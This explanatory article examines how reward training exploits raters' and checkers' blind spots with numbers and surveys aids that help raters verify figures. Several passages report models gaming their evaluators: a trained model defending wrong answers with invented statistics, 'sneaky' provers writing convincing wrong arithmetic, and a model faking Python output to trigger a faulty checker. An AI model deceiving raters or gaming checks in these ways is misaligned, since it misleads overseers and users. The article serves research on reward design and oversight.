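The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the first reading reward and by 18.3 points on programming, while correctness barely improved. With the first reading reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, as the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained the model on true correctness instead, correctness rose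 and false positives increased much less.

The programs show how raters' testing habits can lead to weaknesses in a model. In the pilot study, the students had relied on a few simple tests without large integers. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. An evaluator accepted one of the trained model's programs although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The researchers don't report how many of the trained model's wrong programs failed on large numbers.

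In one reading example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about free access to research journals with invented quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In one quotation, the gain to Australia's GDP was "$25.8 million/year, or 0.03 percent". If both figures were right, Australia's GDP would be $86 billion, but in 2008 it was about a trillion dollars. The evaluator could have noticed this without finding the source, but had only three minutes to read the argument, check it against the passage and do the division.

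This is a single case, and neither task tests numerical claims separately. Most of the reading questions are about what a passage means, and a program can be wrong for reasons unrelated to numbers.

### A failed replication

The experiment also had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. When the critics reran the original training with the Arena reward, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

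They then switched to a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the Arena reward and did not repeat the human evaluations. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the programs' length, which may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read.

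Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either. The critics point out that the paper never mentions it.

The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, but the flawed version still helps show what happens with numbers that nobody checks. A reward model that has never seen the passage can reward an answer only for sounding right, and one trained on ratings from people who didn't check a figure has much the same limitation. The repaired version suggests that when the reward contains information about correctness, training uses it. If so, the damage should mostly be limited to the kinds of numbers that raters miss, and a model could become more accurate overall while still getting those wrong.

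### Arithmetic written to fool a checker

An OpenAI experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to numerical errors. The researchers trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded most for correct solutions that a smaller model rated convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it was rewarded most for wrong solutions that the smaller model rated convincing. The researchers repeatedly retrained the smaller model to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

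People with limited time then judged the solutions. They judged helpful solutions more accurately as training went on, and sneaky ones less accurately. Errors that were hard for the small model to catch were also hard for people, although the reward had not included human judgements. This shows that training can produce wrong arithmetic that people accept. It doesn't show that RLHF would do so without being set up to, because the researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers.

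Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right final answer. It became accurate, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. A reward based on an answer key can therefore make a model's final answers more accurate while making its working harder for raters to check.

### Over-optimisation

When further training keeps raising the learned reward but lowers true quality, researchers call it over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, and checked those answers against the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, the gain in the gold score approximately followed this formula:

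gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b.

A developer who can see the gold score can stop optimizing near its peak. The closest substitute is usually a fresh set of human ratings, which works if the reward model has picked up quirks that raters don't share. But if raters can't see the error, their ratings may keep rising after correctness has started to fall, so the developer can't rely on them to decide when to stop.

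### Random errors and J

Researchers have studied faulty rewards in most detail for verifiable rewards, where a program gives an answer 1 or 0 and the experimenter can plant mistakes in it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. They use a single number, J, to describe how well a checker separates right from wrong:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

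Suppose a checker accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Then J is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. A wrong answer earns 0.6 on average and a correct one 0.9, so J is also the gap between their average rewards. The usual algorithms compare each answer with others to the same question, so the 0.6 that both kinds of answer share cancels out and the gap remains. If both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips shrank the gap between preference labels in the previous section.

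*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if errors are random, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, the share of correct answers grows, and errors only slow that growth. When J is zero, the share has no systematic change, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. The team tested this by training a small model on Python problems with randomly altered rewards. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the problems.

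| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that missed errors do more harm than false alarms, though the difference is small. In theory, every run with a positive J should eventually reach the same accuracy, but Rad and colleagues stopped the runs after 1,410 steps, too early to test this.

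Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps, or if a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

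### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J assumes that an answer's chance of wrongly passing or failing depends only on whether it is correct. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that chance depends on something in the answer that the policy can change. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with various faults in the checker. Qwen3-1.7B began at 20.6% accuracy and OLMo3-7B at 16.2%.

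| Fault in the checker | Qwen's final accuracy | OLMo's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers off by less than 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
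| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly did little harm, but the "python" fault left Qwen at 0.6% instead of 85.6%, far below where it started. The model wrote Python-like code, which it could not run, and made up the output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

The model settled on this strategy because an answer containing "python" always earned a reward of 1, while an honest attempt early in training succeeded about one time in five and so earned about 0.2 on average. Answers that began with "Certainly" also always earned 1, but the model could add the word and still do the sum properly, so its accuracy merely stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues call this kind of stall a plateau.

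J doesn't predict the collapse. The "python" checker never rejected a correct answer, so J couldn't fall below zero. J was high at first if few wrong answers contained the word, and it approached zero only as the model learned to use the word. A developer who measured the checker's error rates before training would have found little wrong.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how often the trigger appeared at the start and whether answers with the trigger were more or less accurate than the others. Common triggers caused collapse if they went with wrong answers and plateaus if they went with correct ones. Rare triggers that went with wrong answers usually had no effect, because the model stopped producing them before it could benefit. In one run, a model that initially never wrote "python" trained normally.

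The near-miss results are the most relevant to numerical blind spots. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. All the answers to a question then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or below the correct value. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the reward now pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

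### Which kind of error is a numerical blind spot?

Raters' occasional slips are close to random and should mainly slow training. But raters also consistently miss certain kinds of numerical error, and the policy can exploit some of these more than others.

When raters don't know a figure and accept anything plausible, such as twice a country's true population, they resemble the near-miss checker. The model will probably learn to give plausible figures and then plateau, because making them accurate earns little extra reward. If raters tend to err in one direction, as when people underestimate compound growth, the one-sided results suggest an outcome worse than a plateau.

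A precise-looking figure is an easy trigger because a model can produce one at any time. If the model calculates first and then reports more digits, the effect should be like that of "Certainly". If inventing a figure is easier than calculating one, the effect could be closer to that of "python".

Base-rate errors may be worst of all, because people can prefer the wrong answer even when the model does nothing to encourage it. If raters were wrong as often as the Cologne students were about the genetic test, and accepted only the answer they would have given themselves, they would accept the wrong answer 85% of the time and reject the correct one 85% of the time:

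J = 1 − 0.85 − 0.85 = −0.7

On questions like this, training would teach the model to make the mistake. Raters who read a good explanation might do better than the students, so −0.7 is an illustration rather than an estimate.

### From programmed rewards to learned ones

Gupta and Joshi mostly exclude reward models trained on human preferences, so applying these results to RLHF takes some inference. Wrong rewards may do less damage there because a policy usually trains on many kinds of question at once, a penalty limits how far it can drift, and developers collect new labels as it changes. A learned reward also gives a graded score instead of 1 or 0, so it can still score two answers differently when a programmed checker would accept both.

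A learned reward may be easier to exploit in one respect, though, because its scores are fixed. If an error fools 60% of raters, a reward model trained on their judgments gives the wrong answer an advantage every time. By contrast, when the "python" fault worked only half the time, Egashira's models no longer exploited it, and their accuracy came close to normal.

Experiments with AI judges support the idea that policies can exploit learned graders. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers with certain stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. None of these biases was about numbers. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained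 a policy used a Qwen model.

Occasional correct feedback can limit the harm. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checkers with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. In RLHF, the closest equivalent would be to mix in labels from raters who had worked out the figures.

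## Tools and displays that help raters check numbers

Raters could limit the damage by working out the figures before they label, but they often lack the time and sometimes the skill. Developers can help by changing what they show raters and what they ask of them. The right aid depends on the mistake. A chart can help a rater compare two correct figures, but it won't reveal that a figure is false.

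### Displays for ratios

Putting both counts over the same total corrects denominator neglect (comparing counts while overlooking the totals). In the Estatin example, 5 deaths among 100 treated patients become 40 among 800, which a reader can compare directly with the 80 deaths among 800 untreated patients. An icon array shows one circle for each patient, with the deaths in black, so the reader sees the deaths and the size of the group together.

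Garcia-Retamero and colleagues report results for both remedies. The table gives the share of participants who misjudged the drug's benefit:

| Presentation | Low numeracy | High numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups, numbers only | 74% | 26% |
| Unequal groups, with icon arrays | 42% | 15% |
| Equal groups, numbers only | 56% | 6% |

The arrays reduced wrong estimates by about two fifths at both levels of numeracy. Making the groups equal in size reduced them by more than three quarters among the more numerate, but by only a quarter among the less numerate. Equal group sizes stop the counts from misleading people, but participants still had to convert the counts to deaths per 1,000, and the less numerate may have made mistakes in that step. In a related experiment with 168 people, the benefit of the arrays also depended on graph literacy, the ability to understand charts.

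In a rating tool, software would have to draw the array from the figures in the AI's answer. The array could show a rater that "prevents 94% of deaths" doesn't follow from those figures. But if the answer misreported the trial, the array would show the false figures just as clearly.

Number lines are another way to display ratios. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024), 1,000 American adults interpreted invented data about either a ban on carrying concealed handguns or a skin cream. The data could mislead readers in the same way as the Estatin example. Suppose crime rises in 223 cities with a ban and falls in 75, while it rises in 107 cities without a ban and falls in 21. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without, so the cities with a ban did better, but a reader who compares 223 with 107 will conclude the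 opposite.

Half of the participants first saw the numbers in a table. The other half saw them on two lines of equal length, one above the other, with increases in red and decreases in green. Participants chose between two interpretations, so guessing would be right about half the time. With the table, 43% chose correctly, compared with 56% with the lines.

The article's abstract wrongly describes this as "75 percent greater accuracy". The 75% refers to the odds of a correct answer, meaning correct answers divided by incorrect ones. The odds were 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 with the lines and 0.43/0.57 = 0.75 with the table, so they were about 1.7 times as high with the lines (1.75 after adjustment for other factors). Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, or 30%. Many raters would miss this kind of error because the number is real and only its description is wrong.

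Yu and Opfer had registered five hypotheses, although they did so after analysing data from the first 429 people. The first, that lines would improve accuracy, held. So did the prediction that practice with the lines would help people read a table afterwards, but it raised their accuracy only from 43% to 50%. The other three failed:

- The lines did not help more with gun control than with skin cream.
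- Numeracy did not increase political bias.
- The lines did not change how numeracy and political bias were related.

In an unplanned analysis, Yu and Opfer used people's prior beliefs about the ban or the cream instead of their politics. Numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with those beliefs, and the lines did not reliably change this. Choosing numerate raters may therefore help less when figures contradict the raters' expectations. All of these results are harder to interpret because the more numerate participants did better when the correct answer was an increase but worse when it was a decrease. Something besides skill with ratios must have influenced the answers.

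### Recomputing a number instead of reading it over

A person can check a figure by comparing it with the source or by producing it again. Researchers have compared these two ways of checking data typed from paper into a computer. In visual checking, someone types the data once and then compares the screen with the paper. In double entry, someone types everything twice, and software flags any mismatch.

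The claim that visual checking leaves 30 times as many errors as double entry appears to come from an experiment in Barchard and Pace's *Preventing human error* (2011). They randomly assigned 195 students to double entry, visual checking or single entry with no check, and each student entered 30 data sheets. Visual checking left 2,958% more errors than double entry, or about 30.6 times as many, and was not significantly better than single entry.

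Even with visual checking, students typed about 99% of the entries correctly, so the ratio makes the difference sound bigger than it was. But the few errors were enough to give 66% of the students who checked visually a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's consistency.

Double entry has remained the most accurate method in other studies, though the size of its advantage varies. *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) found that visual checking left 14 times as many errors as double entry. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), 412 students looked for errors that the researchers had planted in 20 data sheets, and double entry was again the most accurate. Reading the data aloud without a partner was faster, but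 it was more accurate than visual checking for only one type of data.

When the double-entry students made errors, they had made their two entries match each other instead of the original sheet, sometimes adding a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest asking a new person to resolve the mismatches. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes this arrangement, with two people entering the data independently and a third settling any differences.

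A developer could adapt this for rating by having two raters calculate a figure without seeing the model's, and sending the question to a third if their results differ. A rater who can see the model's figure may adjust the calculation until it matches, as the students did with their entries.

Recomputation works well against slips, because two people who each mistype 1% of numbers independently will both get the same number wrong only once in 10,000 times. It helps much less when people share a misunderstanding. On the genetic test question, which 85% of the Cologne students got wrong, two students working independently would both be wrong 72% of the time, disagree about 26% of the time and both be right only 2% of the time. A third student asked to settle a disagreement would probably choose the wrong answer.

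Calculators introduce errors of their own. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, cite their laboratory work suggesting that people mistype about 3.5% of numbers without noticing. At that rate, a calculation with four typed numbers has a 13% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake:

1 − 0.965⁴ = 0.13

The design of the calculator can make this worse. On the iPhone calculator of the time, someone who left out a digit and accidentally divided by zero saw an error message, but could keep typing and get a plausible answer of 10 when the correct answer was about 11.43. A rater who gets a different figure from the model's should therefore repeat the calculation before marking the model wrong.

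### Solving the problem before judging the answer

Some projects already require annotators to work through problems themselves. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 4,000 maths questions and 2,000 answers, many with errors. They recruited 30 graduate students in science and engineering, plus 10 reviewers, and screened them for mathematics and English. The annotators solved each question before deciding whether it was sound. They had to name the type of any error they found and justify the decision in writing. For wrong answers, they also had to mark the earliest error that made the solution invalid.

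The last rule separates two mistakes that an annotator might confuse. If a solution sets up the wrong equation and later adds 5 + 5 + 2 to get 10, the annotator marks the equation, and marks the sum only if the equation is right.

Two reviewers checked every label independently, and the researchers dropped the work of any annotator whose accuracy fell below 90%. Agreement on whether an answer was correct was 0.87 for the simpler answers and 0.76 for the harder ones, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The work cost about $50,000, or roughly $8 per item in the final set, which is many times what Hosking's crowd workers earned for a pair of answers.

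This shows that careful annotation is feasible, but not that solving the problems first made it accurate. Liang and colleagues had no comparison group that judged answers without solving the problems themselves, and their annotators were unusually well qualified. The annotators could use calculators and reference materials, but the researchers didn't measure whether these helped.

A small experiment comes closer to testing whether raters judge better when they work independently. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English to judge answers to competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers with the model's working and eight without it. Half of the 40 answers in the experiment were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it.

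With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance. The result still counts against the idea that a capable rater needs to see the model's working. It also fits the solve-first approach, because a student who sees only a final number has little choice but to solve the problem. But these students could see the model's answer while they worked, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the answer were hidden until they had finished.

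### Dividing the work between people and AI

Solving everything by hand takes a lot of work, so another option is to have humans work only on the cases where AI is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. They trained an AI fact-checker to search the web, quote evidence and judge whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

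The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual human raters, recruited online without any test of fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while human majorities were right 71.3%.

Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest. This added about 30 correct verdicts:

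280 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 30

Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The method works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, because a wrong number that it accepted in nearly all 50 runs would never reach a person.

The researchers then tested whether the fact-checker could also help the human raters with the uncertain sentences. Separate groups of about 72 people saw either no AI output or one of nine versions of it. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Only one version significantly improved on this, raising accuracy to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict. The p-value was 0.023, but with nine versions tested, one such result could be chance.

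The other versions failed because raters tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right 86% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

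A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without any reasoning. Having the AI argue for both verdicts didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the arguments.

In a follow-up, raters who saw the evidence judged some sentences by majority vote, and the AI judged the rest. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, two points better than the same combination with unaided raters. Practice may explain part of this gain, because the aided raters worked later and some may have taken part in earlier rounds. By a third round, the accuracy of individual unaided raters on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate.

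The accuracy figures cover all kinds of factual sentences, so the effect on wrong numbers could be larger or smaller. Search results seem most promising for published figures, such as a country's population. They are less likely to help with a percentage the model calculated itself, because no website will contain it.

### Explanations that hide errors

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gives stronger support for showing sources instead of explanations. They asked 162 Americans to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the details. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

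| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Share of details accepted | Share of wrong details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If 30% of the details are wrong, the share caught is:

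(accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the AI explanations, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.405. The result is approximate because 30% was an average across participants.

People who saw the explanations accepted nearly all the correct details and most of the wrong ones. Their J, which measures how well a checker separates right from wrong, was about 0.39, compared with about 0.65 for people who saw either the full article or the paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and someone who accepted every detail would have been right 70% of the time. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might choose the explanations because they were the fastest.

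The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers told the AI to justify every detail, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. An assistant that looked for mistakes might do better. Participants were no less confident when they saw the explanations, so asking raters how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

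At least one of the planted errors was numerical. An article about the capercaillie, a threatened bird, reported that giving predators other food cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The altered version reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Irons and colleagues did not analyse the numerical errors separately, but they found that people judged lists and summaries, including the main findings, more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanations. The type of help made little difference for simple details such as the location of a study.

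People also rely more on an answer when it comes with an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI. They varied whether each answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

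People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Contradictions could help raters spot some numerical errors, such as a total that doesn't match its parts, but not errors that an answer carries through consistently.

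Preference training may also remove clues that raters could use. Zhu and colleagues tested a small model, Tulu 3.1, at different stages of its training, using AI raters to judge its answers to GSM8K word problems. When the raters read the model's working, they caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they had missed from the final answer alone before preference training, and 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing made the wrong answers more convincing, but they didn't isolate the cause.

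For maths, rewriting the explanation to compare the solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem helped the AI raters. Changing only the explanations' style or expressed confidence did not consistently help. Human raters could also benefit from comparing attempts, since two that end in different numbers can't both be right.

### Deciding what to check

Evidence and calculators help only if the rater uses them. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to a question about checking AI output, 75% said they checked it at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine.

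These are self-reports from the general public, not from paid raters, and they probably overstate how much checking happens. But the reasons people gave for not checking apply to rating too. Some trusted the AI because it had been right before, and others said that checking took too long or defeated the purpose of using AI. A rater who is paid a fixed amount per item has an even clearer reason to skip checking.

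About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit could miss hard-to-detect errors. A rater who relied on it would catch a claim that a billion seconds is three days, but probably not a dose with a misplaced decimal point.

The survey also asked people to mark phrases they liked or disliked in possible warnings. They disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes but liked instructions to verify the results, and some wanted to know how to do so. These preferences don't show whether the warnings would make people check more, but they suggest that "work out the area of each pan" would be a better instruction to a rater than "check for errors".

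### Which aids have faced numerical errors

| Aid | What researchers tested it on | How far the result applies to wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal totals and icon arrays | Estimates of a drug's benefit | Directly, when people misread correct ratios |
| Number lines | Comparisons between two groups | Directly, but accuracy stayed close to chance |
| Double entry | Data copied from paper | Directly for copying slips; plausible for calculations |
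| Solving first | Maths questions and answers | Plausible, but without a comparison group |
| Search results, retrieved passages and sources | Facts of many kinds | Plausible, mainly for published figures |
| Calculators | Errors in typing numbers | Plausible for arithmetic, if the rater chooses the right calculation |

Icon arrays have the best evidence of reducing a systematic numerical mistake, and a developer could add them to answers that compare risks. They might also help with base rates, by showing the few true positives beside the many false ones, but the Estatin experiments didn't test that. For arithmetic, the data-entry results suggest it is better to ask raters to work out the figure themselves than to reread it.

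Unit errors probably need a combination of aids. A unit converter would show the right dose, but only if the rater thought to use it. A rating tool could pick out the dose, prompt the rater to enter it in milligrams, and only then show the model's conversion. Researchers could test this by inserting tenfold errors into otherwise identical answers and counting how many were caught by raters using the tool and by raters working as usual.

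## Splitting answers into claims and steps that can be checked

In what researchers call decomposition, they divide an answer into small claims or steps and judge each one separately. A dose, for example, has to be separated from the surrounding paragraph before a tool can ask a rater to check it. Raters then get a list of items to check, so they don't have to spot the doubtful figures themselves.

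### One sentence taken apart

This sentence about a fictional city makes three numerical claims: "From 2015 to 2023, Northport's yearly library budget rose by 60% from $20 million, and the city now spends $80 per resident on libraries." Each claim has a value, a unit, a period and a source, and two also have a denominator, the quantity the writer divided by.

| Part | The rise | The starting budget | The amount per resident |
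|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 60 | 20 million | 80 |
| Unit | Percent | Dollars a year | Dollars per person a year |
| Denominator | The 2015 budget | None | Residents |
| Period | 2015 to 2023 | 2015 | 2023 |
| Source | City budgets for both years | City budget for 2015 | City budget and population estimate for 2023 |

Suppose the city's budgets show $20 million in 2015 and $32 million in 2023. Since 20 × 1.6 = 32, the starting budget and the rise are both right. To check the amount per resident, the rater also needs the population, which was 800,000 in 2023:

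$32 million / 800,000 = $40

The sentence doubles the true figure. Dividing $32 million by $80 gives 400,000, which is the number of people with a library card, so the writer reported an amount per cardholder as an amount per resident.

A rater who checked only the value could easily miss this. If the library's annual report gives the figure as "$80 per cardholder", a quick search would find the number in an official source.

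### Rating each step of a calculation

Each step of a calculation can be right or wrong, so raters can check the steps separately. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had raters check a model's solutions to GSM8K word problems. Each rater saw the problem, a correct reference solution and the model's solution. The rater then marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that contained an incorrect statement or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its ending.

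Step labels can catch errors that an answer key misses. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model's calculations, 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, were right, but its explanation for the last step was that "there are 2 days in a day". In another problem, a leaking boat takes on 16 litres of water. The model's working confused litres per foot with litres per second and ended at 1.6 litres, but its final answer was still 16.

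Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained to imitate human solutions with one rewarded only for correct final answers. The two models got the final answer wrong about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). But among solutions with correct final answers, 11.4% of the first model's had a mistake in the working, compared with 19.8% of the second's.

Human step labels may not be essential for school maths, though. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. Its scores agreed with the raters' step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this result may be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. A business plan can contain a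 wrong percentage and still reach a sensible conclusion, so rewarding only the conclusion would teach a model less about getting the percentage right.

### How reliable step labels are

Uesato and colleagues vetted their raters more carefully than most projects do. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, for which three of the researchers had agreed on the answers. Only 21 of 91 passed. The researchers then gave a fifth of the training problems to more than one rater and dropped anyone who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. They dropped four of the 21, who had produced about 20% of the labels. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found that these four had usually been wrong, even though they had passed the test and been shown a correct solution to each problem.

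The remaining raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. But the model usually got the training problems wrong, so most solutions had a fairly obvious mistake. Raters agreed much less about solutions that ended in the right answer. They gave the same overall verdict on 87% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Raters marked so few of these solutions as faulty that they would have agreed on about 80% of them by chance.

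The error rate for the paper's best model depended on how the raters' marks were combined. On average, each rater marked mistakes in the working of 3.4% of the model's solutions with correct final answers. The figure was 6.8% if one rater's mark was enough to count and 0.0% if both raters had to mark the solution, so the two raters never agreed that any of these solutions was faulty. Raters also marked some correct solutions as faulty. The paper prints five randomly chosen solutions from another model that raters had marked as faulty. In one of them, the rater had objected to a blank line, and the researchers considered the solution correct.

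In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to competition maths problems. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on its maths model, says that well-trained annotators labelled the steps carefully but that about 20% of their labels are wrong. If so, about 160,000 of the labels are wrong.

The evidence for this estimate is thin. *DeepSeekMath* doesn't report an audit of the labels, a sample size or a definition of a wrong label. It supports the figure with a footnote to a comment on GitHub, which hosts the dataset. According to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, the discussion was titled "Question about the correctness of step-level rating". The estimate may be right, but it is better treated as informal. It also measures something different from the 20% in the DeepMind study, which was the share of data that the researchers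 threw out before training.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions another team that struggled with step labels and discarded 30% of its human-checked solutions because the annotators disagreed too much.

### Step labels without raters

Because human step labels are expensive, many developers estimate them by sampling. Software gives a model the solution up to a certain step, has it finish the problem several times, and counts how often it reaches the known answer:

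score of a step = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. Developers can train on this fraction or round it to "correct" or "incorrect".

Sampling measures whether a model can get from a step to the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that a correct step can look wrong if the model is too weak to finish the problem, and a wrong step can look correct if the model fixes the mistake later. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Labelling nearly a million steps for the paper, with eight continuations each, took about 23,040 hours on A100 chips, or 83 seconds of chip time per step.

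Human labels still seem to be better than sampled ones for teaching a model to find mistakes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) generated six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems and labelled the steps by sampling. Reward models trained on these labels were much worse at identifying wrong steps than one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K, so the PRM800K labels are useful even if a fifth of them are wrong. Correcting the sampled labels also helps. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), it raised a small model's average score on four sets of maths problems from 30.4 to 44.3.

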